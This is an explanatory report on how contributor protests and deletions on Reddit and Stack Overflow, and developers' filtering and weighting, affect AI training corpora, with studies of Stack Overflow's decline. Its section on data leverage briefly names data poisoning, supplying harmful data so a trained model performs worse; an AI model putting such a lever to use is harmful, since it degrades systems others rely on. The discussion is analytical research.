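# Collective withdrawal of expert contributions and the quality of AI training data

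## What does it mean for experts to withdraw their contributions from AI training?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text. Developers train a model on trillions of words, adjusting it until it predicts the next word well. The text, code or images a model learns from are called its training corpus. Developers measure a text corpus in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the text comes from the public web, and the people who wrote it were usually writing for one another, without payment from any AI company.

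Some of the writing used to train AI models takes specialist knowledge, such as a correct answer to a hard programming question or an encyclopedia article on a rare disease. Models get much of their specialist knowledge from these expert contributions. Withdrawal means deleting, withholding or blocking material to try to stop AI developers from training on it. Some contributors to the discussion site Reddit and the programming site Stack Overflow have deleted their work in protest.

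Public posting can also fall because of substitution, which is unrelated to protest. A programmer who once asked questions on a public forum may now ask a chatbot, so the forum gets neither the question nor the answer. Substitution lowers the number of public posts just as withdrawal does, so researchers cannot tell from that number alone which one caused a decline. The two also call for different remedies, because better terms might win back a protester but offer little to someone who has found a quicker way to get an answer.

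### How developers build a corpus

Developers prepare web data for AI training in four steps. They crawl the web, filter the text, remove duplicates and weight what remains. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives one of the fullest public accounts of this process. The institute is a non-profit laboratory that releases its training data along with its models.

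The web text came from Common Crawl, a non-profit whose software visits public web pages and stores copies. The Olmo team took 104 of its snapshots, the latest from December 2024, which contained 252.6 billion documents. Automatic filters removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English. This cut the collection by 84.6%, to about 38.8 billion documents. The team then removed duplicates, which arise because a crawler visits the same site many times and websites copy one another. Removing exact copies, near-copies and passages that recur across pages cut the number of documents by another 75%, to 9.7 billion.

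Weighting determines how often the model trains on each remaining page. The team sorted the pages by topic with WebOrganizer, a tool from *Organize the Web* (2025), and scored each page for quality, which produced 480 bins (24 topics in 20 quality bands). It then trained many very small models, each on a different blend, and used their results to calculate which blend would work best. That blend was weighted heavily towards science, mathematics and software. The team also repeats the highest-scoring pages within each topic. In one illustration, it discards the lowest-scoring 40% and repeats the top 5% seven times. The scores come from a program that learned to recognise good text from examples, including ELI5, a set of questions and answers from a Reddit forum, so what forum writers posted has influenced how other people's pages are scored.

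Some developers use a much simpler weighting rule. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a small model built for outside audit, weights each source in proportion to its size on disk, so a source that loses half its text loses about half its weight. Under the Olmo procedure, the developers can repeat the surviving half, though they avoid repeating any source more than roughly four to seven times because further repetition helps less.

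Filtering can also discard expert text that nobody has withdrawn. A rule against too many symbols, for instance, will easily remove a page of equations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that standard filters, at their usual settings, would remove 80–88% of the tokens in web pages on science and engineering, code, and mathematics, or roughly 1.8 trillion tokens. The team switched to separate rules for technical pages. Anyone who finds expert material missing from a corpus therefore has to rule out filtering before attributing the gap to withdrawal.

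### Where expert material enters

The main Olmo corpus contains 5.93 trillion tokens. Some of its sources are clearly specialist, and the developers used several of those more than once.

| Source | Share of tokens | Tokens used, relative to tokens available |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code from the hosting site GitHub | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Web pages on mathematics | 2.56% | 4.5 |
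| Papers from arXiv, a public archive of research | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Everything below the first row adds up to about 24%. Question-and-answer sites and forums have no row of their own; any content from them is counted under general web pages. They are named only in a later, much smaller stage of training, on 100 billion tokens of selected material. In that stage, 5.9% of the tokens come from Reddit discussions that another AI model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions, and 3.0% come from questions based on Wikipedia passages. *Olmo 3* reports that, in a trial, a model trained half on the Reddit questions and half on web pages scored 3 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, than one trained on web pages alone. Some of that gain may come from practice with the exam's format.

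Such sources make up a much larger share of other corpora. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, makes up 13.5% of the tokens in its training mix. The share is that high because the developers repeat Stack Exchange six times, having trained a separate test model on each source and found that the amount of text in a source was a poor guide to its quality. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an older comparison, also shows wide variation between corpora. The most common site in C4, a broad web corpus, accounts for less than 0.05%, while arXiv supplies more than 12% of the documents in a corpus named RedPajama. The effect of losing a single site could therefore range from negligible to substantial, depending on the corpus.

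None of these figures describes the models that most people use. In 2020, OpenAI listed the sources of GPT-3's training data and how heavily each was weighted, but the leading laboratories no longer publish such lists. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. They were least open about the properties of their training data, with an average score of 15%. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, disclosed neither the size of their data nor its mix of subjects.

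Disclosure laws have so far revealed little about what training data contains. The European Union has required a public summary of training data for new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Accountability Lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that none of the summaries it assessed named the specific websites a company had crawled, although the official template asks for them. Most providers said they used Common Crawl but did not specify which version. OpenAI and Anthropic responded to a similar California law with broad descriptions, PYMNTS reported in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check directly whether the corpus behind a leading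 chatbot has lost expert text, and have to rely on open corpora, the websites themselves and experiments on smaller models.

### The forms of withdrawal

The effect of a withdrawal depends on whether it applies to the stock of material already published and copied or to the flow of new material. Copied material can stay in use for years. The Olmo models, released in late 2025, learned from a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia and a set of arXiv papers that ends in April 2023. Removing an article from Wikipedia in 2024 would not have changed that copy.

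| Form | Who decides | Effect on the stock | Effect on the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting old posts | Contributor, where the site allows it | Later crawls miss the posts; earlier copies remain | None |
| Overwriting old posts | Contributor, where the site allows it | Later crawls collect the replacement text; earlier copies remain | None |
| Ceasing to post | Contributor | None | Less new material |
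| Moving to private channels | Contributor, or a moderator who closes a whole forum | None if one person moves; a closed forum also hides its old posts from later crawls | People still write, but crawlers cannot read it |
| Blocking crawlers | Site owner | Later crawls miss old pages; earlier copies remain | Crawlers miss new pages |

Earlier copies do not always remain in the corpus. When the Olmo pipeline finds near-identical versions of a page, it keeps the most recent one. If a contributor deletes or overwrites one answer on a long page, the edited page may still count as a near-copy of the old one. The pipeline then keeps only the edited page, and the original answer disappears from the corpus. If the contributor changes so much that the versions no longer match, both remain. A small edit may therefore remove an earlier copy that a drastic edit would leave in place, at least in a corpus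 that combines many snapshots.

Many people who leave a site never delete anything. A study of the dating app Grindr found that only a minority of users who removed the app tried to close their accounts or erase their data. If experts behave the same way, most departures reduce new contributions but leave existing ones in place.

Unlike the other forms of withdrawal, blocking may happen without the contributor having any say. The usual instrument is robots.txt, a file that lists which automated crawlers may read which pages of a website. One line can cover millions of posts, including those of people who would have gladly let AI developers use them. The file works only if the crawler's operator respects it. The Olmo team says its crawler for academic PDFs respected robots.txt and did not bypass paywalls. To block a particular crawler, a site owner also has to know its name, and the AI Accountability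 Lab found that some companies, such as Mistral, leave the name out of their summaries.

### Data leverage

The idea that contributors could bargain by withdrawing their contributions is older than ChatGPT. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) generalises it as "data leverage", the power people have because computing technologies depend on data they generate. A group exerts this power by taking, or threatening to take, actions with data that harm an organisation's technology or help its competitors.

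The framework describes three such actions, called levers. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. In data poisoning, they supply false or harmful data so that a model trained on it performs worse. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor of the company they want to pressure. The criteria for assessing each lever are its barriers to entry, the legal and ethical problems it raises, and its potential impact.

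Data strikes face moderate barriers, because giving up a useful service is hard and the loss of data tends to hurt the strikers' own experience most. They raise the fewest legal and ethical problems of the three. Anyone may stop posting, but a strike by deletion needs a legal right to erase data and some assurance that the company will not keep a model already trained on it. There is a precedent for deleting such models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete its customers' photographs and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. Vincent and colleagues rate the potential impact of data strikes as moderate. A model's learning curve, the relation between the amount of training data and the model's error, usually flattens as data grows, so a small strike against a company with plenty of data removes only the data that improved the model least.

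Conscious data contribution, in which people give their data to a competitor, benefits from the same curve because a small competitor is still on the steep part. Earlier simulations suggested that about 20% of a system's users could bring a rival to around 80% of the best performance it could reach. The barriers are low, since people can keep using the old service. The legal and ethical problems are moderate, because one person's data often reveals something about others. *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025) extends the approach to chatbot conversations, which users could give to another developer as training material. The framework has also led to a mathematical theory of such campaigns, called algorithmic collective action. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) covers the case in which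 several groups act on the same model at once.

Expert posts on the public web fit the framework less well than its main examples. Someone who stops rating films on a streaming service deprives that service, whereas someone who deletes a programming answer deprives other programmers first and then every AI developer. Vincent and colleagues saw this difficulty in resources that everyone uses, such as Wikipedia, and thought it very likely that strikes there would do substantially more harm than good. They also pointed out that contributing to such resources tends to favour rich firms, which can afford the computing power to exploit them. The framework does give one reason to look at experts. A system's heaviest contributors influence it out of proportion to their number, so a strike need not be large if it recruits the right people.

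### What "quality" means

Developers usually measure the quality of training data with a single number, either how closely a page resembles examples of good text or how well a test model performs after training on a source. These scores are useful for building a corpus, but they don't show what it has lost when experts withdraw. Measuring five properties separately helps identify that loss.

Accuracy is the share of statements or answers that are correct when someone checks them, for example by running the code. Coverage of rare subjects is the amount of sound material on topics that few people write about, such as a little-used programming library. An average over the whole corpus will not show a loss of this material. Novelty is the share of the material that adds something the corpus does not already contain. Freshness is how recently people wrote the material, which matters most where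 the facts change, as they do with each new version of software.

Variety is how evenly the text is spread over different subjects. *CuraWeb* (2026) measures it by Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the corpus that deals with subject i. H is zero when every document is about the same subject and highest when all subjects have equal shares. A corpus can do well on one property and less well on another. For example, FineWeb-Edu's makers selected its documents for educational value, but in the same comparison more than a third of them were about science and health.

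Each form of withdrawal affects these properties differently. If experts stop posting, their old answers stay as accurate as they were, at least until the subject changes, but the data becomes less fresh. Overwriting old answers lowers the accuracy of the next crawl. Blocking a website removes both its good and bad pages, so accuracy may hold steady while coverage of its subject shrinks.

Whether expert withdrawal matters for AI depends on whether it leaves a smaller or poorer part of the training corpus coming from people who know the subject, and whether models then lose most in expert domains such as programming, medicine or mathematics. Each needs separate evidence. A shift in the corpus need not weaken the model, because developers can repeat the expert pages they still have, as the Olmo team did with code and mathematics. The model could also get worse with hardly any visible shift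 in the corpus, if the missing answers made up few tokens but were the only good ones on their subject.

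## What happened when Reddit and Stack Overflow contributors protested?

Contributors to Reddit and Stack Overflow have held three well-known protests since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In June 2023, moderators closed thousands of Reddit's forums. From June to August that year, moderators and other contributors went on strike across Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. In May 2024, some Stack Overflow users deleted or overwrote their own answers after the company agreed to supply data to OpenAI. All three protests involved AI to some degree, but only the May 2024 deletions were mainly a protest against AI training.

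| Protest | Main grievance | What contributors withheld | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit blackout, June 2023 | Fees that forced popular outside apps to close | Access to whole forums, for days or weeks | Reddit kept the fees and the apps closed |
| Stack Exchange strike, June–August 2023 | A rule that stopped moderators removing most AI-written answers | Moderation, and some questions, answers and votes | The company changed the rule and promised to keep publishing its data |
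| Stack Overflow deletions, May 2024 | The supply of users' answers to OpenAI | Old answers | Moderators restored posts and suspended accounts; the deal went ahead |

### The Reddit blackout

Reddit consists of subreddits, forums on particular subjects run by unpaid moderators. Many people read and moderated them through apps from outside developers. These apps fetched posts through Reddit's application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. Access had been free, but in April 2023 Reddit announced that heavy users would have to pay $0.24 per 1,000 requests from 1 July. The developer of Apollo, an app with about 900,000 daily users, put his bill at around $20 million a year, according to Fortune's *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023). He and the makers of other popular apps said they would shut their apps down.

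Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the main reason for the fees was that developers had been training language models on Reddit comments for free, according to *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025). The protesters had other concerns. *Reddit blackout announcements* (2024), a collection of pinned posts from 5,351 subreddits on the organisers' lists, describes these as the cost to outside apps, the possible loss of moderators' tools, and a fear that Reddit would make the site worse to earn more from it. The organisers' main demand was for fees low enough for the apps to survive. This would not have kept posts away from AI developers, and cheaper access could have made Reddit's text easier to collect in bulk.

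The blackout began on Monday 12 June. Moderators set their subreddits to private, which hid old and new posts from outsiders. Almost 7,000 subreddits went private that day, according to *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), which describes an experiment running on Reddit at the time. Fortune reported that nearly 9,000 went private over the week and more than 4,000 were still closed on Friday. Huffman refused to change course and said the closed subreddits would not stay offline indefinitely, even if the company had to find new moderators. Reddit cut off the apps on 1 July as planned.

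The web analytics company Similarweb estimated that visits to Reddit's website on 13 June were 7% below an average day earlier that year, and that the average visit lasted 7 minutes 16 seconds, about 16% less than normal (*Reddit Captures 7% to 16% Less Audience Time During Blackout*, 2023). Combined, the two drops suggest that people spent roughly a fifth less time on the site that day. Visits recovered within a week as forums reopened, but traffic to the portal where companies buy advertisements stayed about 20% down until at least 21 June. Reddit's web traffic was already shrinking before the protest and was 8.7% lower in May than a year earlier.

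A short closure has little effect on a training corpus, because a developer who combines many crawls, as the Olmo team did, can get the same pages from an earlier or later crawl.

### Who left after the apps closed

The loss of contributors could have lasted much longer than the blackout. Reddit's data does not show who used the closed apps, so to measure this loss, Waltenberger and colleagues studied everyone who had posted at least once between January and November 2023 in the six subreddits devoted to particular apps. These 9,125 people wrote about 5.4 million comments across Reddit in those months. The researchers compared February to May, before the protest, with August to November, after the apps had closed.

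| Group | Measure, daily average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App users | Active users | 3,263 | 2,548 | −22% |
| App users | Comments | 17,404 | 14,610 | −16% |
| App users who had threatened to leave | Active users | 75 | 41 | −45% |
| App users who had threatened to leave | Comments | 463 | 273 | −41% |
| Everyone in ten popular subreddits | Active users | 127,200 | 126,725 | No significant change |

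*Reddit Rehab* describes these results as permanent departures by 22% of app users and about 45% of those who had threatened to leave. Both figures measure the fall in the number of people active on an average day, which also drops when people stay but comment less often. Some of the fall is probably ordinary turnover. In the six months before the shutdown, about six people in the sample made their last comment each day. At that rate, about 1,100 people, or 12% of the sample, would have stopped commenting in the six months between the midpoints of the two periods compared. The shutdown certainly drove some people away, since 331 made their last comment on 30 June alone. But the study had no comparison group of similar Reddit users, so it could not show how many of the rest would have left anyway.

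The number of comments fell less than the number of active users. Active users in the sample wrote an average of 5.3 comments a day before the protest and 5.7 afterwards, which suggests that the most prolific writers tended to stay. The study did not measure users' expertise.

The finding of no overall effect comes from the ten subreddits most popular with app users, such as r/askreddit, r/nba and r/politics. If many other users had also left, the totals there should have fallen, but they did not. A smaller loss would not have been visible, because the daily count of active users in these subreddits typically varied by about 11,000. The sample had 715 fewer active users per day after the shutdown, less than 1% of the ten-subreddit total. Results from large general forums also don't show what happened in small specialist ones, where a few departures could matter more.

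Waltenberger and colleagues argue that the protest was larger than the exodus because a small group of moderators could close forums that millions of people used, whether or not those people cared about the fees. Most app users could also keep reading the same forums in Reddit's official app, which was far easier than moving to another site. Some moderators tried to move their communities. Lemmy, a network of independently run forums that resembles Reddit, grew from 1,385 active users in June 2023 to 68,947 in July, then fell back to about 32,000. Lemmy's forums are mostly public, so crawlers can collect the posts. Posts on Discord, a chat service where some other communities went, are much harder to collect.

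### The Stack Exchange strike

Stack Overflow is the largest of the 173 sites on the Stack Exchange network. Contributors earn reputation points when others vote for their posts, and with enough points they can edit, close or delete other people's posts. They also elect a small number of moderators with stronger powers. After ChatGPT's release, newcomers began posting AI-written answers, often unchecked, to earn points quickly. Moderators banned such answers.

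On 29 May 2023 the company that runs the network privately told moderators to stop removing most AI-written content. The policy it published the next day differed from the private version. The company said that moderators' intuition and the available detection software were both unreliable, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). Moderators answered that they relied on a range of signs, and that if AI-written answers could pass as human ones, the sites would eventually become worthless. On 5 June they published a letter announcing a strike. Eventually 125 of the network's roughly 540 moderators signed it, along with many other contributors.

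*AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the strike's causes, based on 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and interviews with 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Interviewees said relations with the company had been deteriorating for years. Many pointed to 2019, when it removed a well-known moderator without warning or a clear reason and several others resigned in protest. One former moderator thought the same AI policy would not have caused a strike in 2015. The interviews are weak evidence of how common such views were, because the researchers contacted 195 people, interviewed only 14, and recruited partly through a Discord server set up for the strike.

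The strikers wanted the site's data to remain open. Stack Exchange normally uploaded a copy of all its public posts, called a data dump, to the Internet Archive every quarter, but it had paused the uploads in March. *The data dump diversion* (2023) recounts that a user pointed out the missing June dump on 7 June, two days after the strike began. The company said it had stopped the dumps until it could put "guardrails" in place against AI companies, DevClass reported, and the strikers added the return of the dumps to their demands. Researchers used the dumps, as did projects such as an offline copy for prisoners and people in Antarctica. The dumps were also a convenient source of training data, so the strikers were resisting the company's attempt to restrict AI developers' access.

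Some contributors objected to AI training. The licence on their posts requires anyone who reuses them to credit the author, which chatbots usually don't do. A former moderator complained to Wu and colleagues that after 15 years of supplying data, contributors were "not even mentioned". But the open letter concerned moderation and the company's failure to consult.

The strikers' main leverage was withholding moderation, although many users also stopped asking, answering and voting. Volunteers switched off SmokeDetector, a program they had written to catch spam. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026), a study of Stack Overflow led from the University of Galway, reports that fewer questions were closed during the strike. One moderator told the researchers that Stack Overflow's review queues would fill immediately if its moderators stopped work, whereas a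 smaller site could manage for several days. A strike of this kind can make training data less accurate without reducing its quantity, because bad posts that volunteers would have removed stay online for crawlers to collect.

Negotiators for both sides announced an agreement on 2 August, and the organisers ended the call to strike on 7 August after participants voted. Moderators could again remove a post if it showed one strong sign of AI authorship or several weaker ones. The company promised to give them at least seven business days to comment on binding new policies, and to keep the data dumps free. Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping platform governmentality*, conclude that the strike changed the network's procedures and technology. They also note that the signs moderators use to recognise AI-written posts are now confidential. The strikers had asked for this secrecy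 so that people posting AI-written answers could not learn to avoid detection.

Some contributors still distrusted the company. A few moved to Codidact, a non-profit question-and-answer site that former Stack Exchange contributors had begun building after the events of 2019. Codidact uses robots.txt to ask AI crawlers to stay away. Others downloaded the data dumps and shared them directly between their computers so that the company could not make the archive disappear. These copies also made it harder for anyone to withdraw their work later.

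### The deletions after the OpenAI deal

On 6 May 2024, Stack Overflow announced that OpenAI would receive the site's questions and answers through a paid API and use them to improve its models. Stack Overflow had already made a similar deal with Google. The announcement on the network's policy forum drew 56,117 views and 1,065 more downvotes than upvotes, according to Scholtz and colleagues. Some users deleted their posts or replaced them with protest messages or random letters. Others changed their usernames to say they no longer fed AI.

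Contributors complained about credit, payment and consent. Scholtz and colleagues followed Stack Overflow from April 2023 to July 2025 and examined 328 responses to four company posts, which announced the deals with OpenAI and Google, a feature based on ChatGPT and the 2025 survey of developers. They hand-coded 81 responses from experienced users, defined as having more than 1,000 reputation points, which about 9% of active users have. In responses about credit, 98% of reactions were negative, compared with 99% in those about payment and 84% in those about control over how the company used people's work. "We are literally curating Google's data set for free," one user wrote. Several wanted a way to refuse AI training altogether.

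Those percentages describe people who cared enough to respond to an announcement and could earn votes from others reading the same discussion, so they do not show what most contributors thought. The researchers say their method cannot support causal claims about the whole site, including any claim that anger over the deals caused people to leave.

Accounts of the number of protesters differ. Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* gave the impression of a large revolt. In an interview for ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit, Stack Overflow*, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, put the number in the "low hundreds", out of 100 million users. He had an interest in making the protest look small, and his figure doesn't show how many answers each protester changed. Scholtz and colleagues show a spike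 around the time of the announcement in rollbacks, in which moderators restore an earlier version of a post. They give no total, and the protest failed to remove the posts that were rolled back.

### What happens to a deleted answer

A programmer who replaced an old Stack Overflow answer with a protest message in May 2024 would probably have seen the original restored quickly. One user who edited highly rated answers said that moderators had reversed the changes within an hour and suspended the account for seven days, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*. Deleting posts is also difficult. *Stack Exchange and digital labor*, a contributor's account of trying to remove a question, quotes the site's refusal, which cited the time and effort other people had put into answering it. Pietschmann, in *Stack Overflow Upset Over Users Deleting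 Answers After OpenAI Partnership*, reproduces an email in which moderators told a user that extensive deletions take a lot of effort to repair.

The programmer could not have withdrawn permission either. Stack Overflow's terms make every contribution "perpetually and irrevocably licensed" to the company. Contributors also publish under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they credit the author and share adaptations on the same terms. Many contributors think AI developers break the licence by training without giving credit. If so, contributors may have a claim against the developers, but deleting the answer would not cancel other people's existing permission to copy it.

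By 2024 there would have been many copies of the answer. It would have appeared in the quarterly data dumps since 2018, which anyone could download from the Internet Archive, and Common Crawl would probably have stored the page too. If Common Crawl's crawler had returned during the hour the protest message was online, it would have collected that message, but it would have found the original again on its next visit. A corpus like Olmo's, which keeps the latest of several near-identical pages, would then still contain the answer.

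Models trained before the deletion would already have learned from the answer. ABC News reported that some chatbots had trained on everything ever posted to Stack Overflow. Editing the page afterwards does not change those models. To be sure of removing the answer's influence, the model's developer would have to retrain it without the answer, and nothing in Stack Overflow's terms lets the programmer demand that.

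Reddit users have more control over the live site, because its moderators do not usually restore what an author removes. ABC News found that Reddit had not tried to punish people who erased or scrambled their comments. Old copies are the greater obstacle to withdrawing comments from Reddit. Pushshift, an archive that researchers used for years, held 733 million posts and 6.2 billion comments from Reddit's first fourteen years, according to *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021). It copied posts soon after people wrote them and could miss later changes, so a comment written in 2015 and deleted in 2023 could remain in the archive. Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in 2023, but other collections continued, and *Reddit Rehab* relies on one that runs to November of that year.

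### Erasure under European law

The law gives people in the European Union another way to remove what they have written. OSnews' *Stack Overflow signs deal with OpenAI, bans users trying to alter answers* suggested that EU contributors consider a removal request under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Article 17 gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent it relied on. ITPro quotes a user who believed that Stack Overflow's terms had removed this right for answers. A company's terms cannot remove the right, but it is narrower than many protesters may have hoped.

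The right to erasure covers personal data, meaning information relating to an identifiable person. A real name or recognisable username beside an answer usually qualifies, as would a passage about the writer's job or health. An explanation of how to sort a list generally would not, once nothing connects it to its writer. A site may therefore be able to meet a request by removing the name and keeping the answer, which helps protect the writer's privacy but takes nothing of value from AI developers.

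Even personal data may stay online, because the regulation makes exceptions for freedom of expression and information and for certain kinds of archiving and research. An organisation that has published the data and must erase it also has to take reasonable steps to tell others who are using it. Some copies may still remain, and how the right applies to a model already trained on the data is less settled.

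### Why deleting removes less than refusing to post

Deletion would do little to a large archive even if every deletion were permanent. A rough calculation shows why, using these assumptions:

- The site holds 58 million posts, a figure that Stack Overflow gave in 2023.
- It receives 100,000 new posts a month (a round number chosen for illustration).
- Each protester has 100 old posts and normally writes 10 new ones a month (also illustrative).
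- Nobody restores a deleted post, and nobody else writes the posts that protesters withhold.

| Protesters | Old posts deleted | Share of stock | New posts withheld each month | Share of flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30,000 | 0.05% | 3,000 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 300,000 | 0.5% | 30,000 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.7% | 100,000 | 100% |

The top row roughly matches Chandrasekar's "low hundreds". In the bottom row, 10,000 people could stop all new posting but delete only 1.7% of the site's existing posts. In general, refusing to post removes a share of the monthly flow that is (b/a) × (S/F) times the share of the stock that deletion removes, where a is the number of old posts per protester, b is the number of new posts each would write in a month, S is the stock and F is the monthly flow. Here that is 0.1 × 580, or 58 times. The result depends on the assumptions. If each protester had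 1,000 old posts, 10,000 of them could delete 17% of the stock, provided every deletion lasted. Even a small share can include the only sound answers on a rare subject, but earlier copies of those answers would remain.

Contributors have to stop posting for a long time before a site loses much text. If 3,000 people had stopped posting for the nine weeks of the 2023 strike, the site would have lost about 62,000 posts under these assumptions, or 0.1% of its existing posts. If posting stopped permanently, nearly all the old answers would remain, but there would be none about software released afterwards. The number of new questions on Stack Overflow has fallen steeply since late 2022, although many of the people who stopped asking may simply have turned to a chatbot.

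## How much of Stack Overflow's decline is protest?

Organised protest explains almost none of Stack Overflow's decline up to the middle of 2023, and probably only a small part of the decline since. By the end of April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, posting had fallen by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. This was before the moderators' strike began and a year before the OpenAI deal. Posting fell most in the programming languages ChatGPT was likely to know best. The later decline is harder to explain because the main studies stop in the spring of 2023.

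### What the question counts measure

The monthly counts come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching a copy of the network's database. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports the results of query 1926661, which counts the questions posted each month, with data to 24 October 2026. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports the same kind of count in August.

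| Month | New questions, October 2026 count | New questions, August 2026 count |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 | 207,204 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 | – |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | 17,938 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | 3,314 |
| September 2026 | 969 | – |

Nearly half of the fall came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The monthly count dropped by about 98,000 between its peak and that month, and by about 108,000 after that.

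A month's count can change because the Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, and people keep deleting them. The July 2026 count was 1,442 in early August. A week later it was 1,304, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), and by October it was 1,175. Deletion can't explain why the December 2025 count rose from 3,314 to 4,166, but restored questions, a change in the database or a reporting error might. Both December figures are at least 96% below the November 2022 count.

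Deletion makes the long-term decline look smaller than it was, since older questions have had more time to be deleted. Stack Overflow (2017) reported over 8,000 questions on a typical day. The Data Explorer now lists at most about 6,000 a day for that year. Some of the gap may arise because a "typical day" means a working day, but deletion probably accounts for much of it.

Question counts also leave out readers, who have always outnumbered writers. Visit counts have problems too. In 2023 Stack Overflow objected to traffic charts circulating on social media, pointing out that it had twice changed, for privacy reasons, how it measured visits. Answer counts are a third measure, and they don't always rise and fall with question counts.

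### What each cause would predict

Protest, substitution and strict moderation should each leave a different pattern in these figures. Many programmers blame strict moderation for driving people away long before ChatGPT.

| | Protest | Substitution | Strict moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| When posting falls | Suddenly, after an announcement that angers contributors | From a model's release, and further as more people use it | Gradually, over many years |
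| What falls first | Answers, since experts supply them | Questions, then answers as there is less to reply to | Questions from newcomers |
| Where it falls most | Wherever the protesters are active, whether or not models do well there | Subjects in which models are strong | Among newcomers, in every subject |

None of these tests is decisive alone, because protest and substitution can look alike. Someone who leaves in anger may take their questions to a chatbot, and an expert who seems to be protesting may have stopped answering because the audience has shrunk.

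### Timing

The most detailed evidence on timing comes from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They compared Stack Overflow with four platforms that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two are mathematics sites, Mathematics Stack Exchange (university level) and MathOverflow (research level), and the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. The other two are programming sites, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, although some people there could use it by disguising their location.

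The researchers used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Their model was

log(posts) = αₚ + λₜ + β × Tₚₜ + εₚₜ

where p is the platform and t is the week. The term αₚ allows for each platform's usual size, and λₜ for anything that affects all the platforms in the same week, such as a holiday. T equals 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, and ε is the remaining variation. That leaves β to measure how far Stack Overflow departed from the others. The data cover 48 weeks before the release and 25 weeks after it, ending in May 2023.

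The estimate of β was −0.163, which means an average fall of 15% over the period (1 − e^−0.163). When the model estimates each week separately, the fall grows as people took up ChatGPT, then settles at about 25% by the end of April 2023. Stack Overflow received roughly 60,000 questions and answers a week before ChatGPT's release and about 40,000 six months later.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call 25% a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the comparison platforms too. It is a lower bound only if nothing else affected Stack Overflow alone in those months. There are only four comparison platforms, and one of them serves Russia, which had gone to war in 2022. However, the result holds when the researchers leave out the Russian and Chinese sites.

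Two other studies found falls of similar size. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) compared each of the 50 most popular topics on Stack Overflow with the same topic a year earlier. In slides on this work, Burtch and colleagues put the fall in questions at about 15%, or 150 fewer per topic each week. They also combined traffic figures from other popular websites to predict how many visits Stack Overflow would have received without ChatGPT. Actual visits were about 12% lower than predicted. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, a later paper in Information Systems Research, estimates that ChatGPT reduced the number of questions by 14% on average and 28% by May 2023.

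| Study | What fell | Compared with | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Questions and answers | Four other platforms | 15% on average, 25% by late April 2023 |
| Burtch and colleagues | Questions in 50 topics | The same topics a year earlier | About 15% |
| Burtch and colleagues | Visits | A weighted mix of other websites | About 12% |
| *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* | Questions | Other activity on Stack Overflow | 14% on average, 28% by May 2023 |

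All of these estimates cover only the period before the strike began on 5 June 2023. Contributors had quarrelled with the company for years, but no new quarrel is known to have begun in the week ChatGPT appeared.

Timing is less helpful for the period after the OpenAI deal. By May 2024, when the deal was announced, weekly posts had already fallen to about 30,000, half the level of two years earlier. But the steepest proportional fall in questions came afterwards, from 398,648 in 2024 to 108,981 in 2025. That was a drop of 73%, compared with 49% the year before. Anger at the deal could have contributed to this drop if it grew rather than faded.

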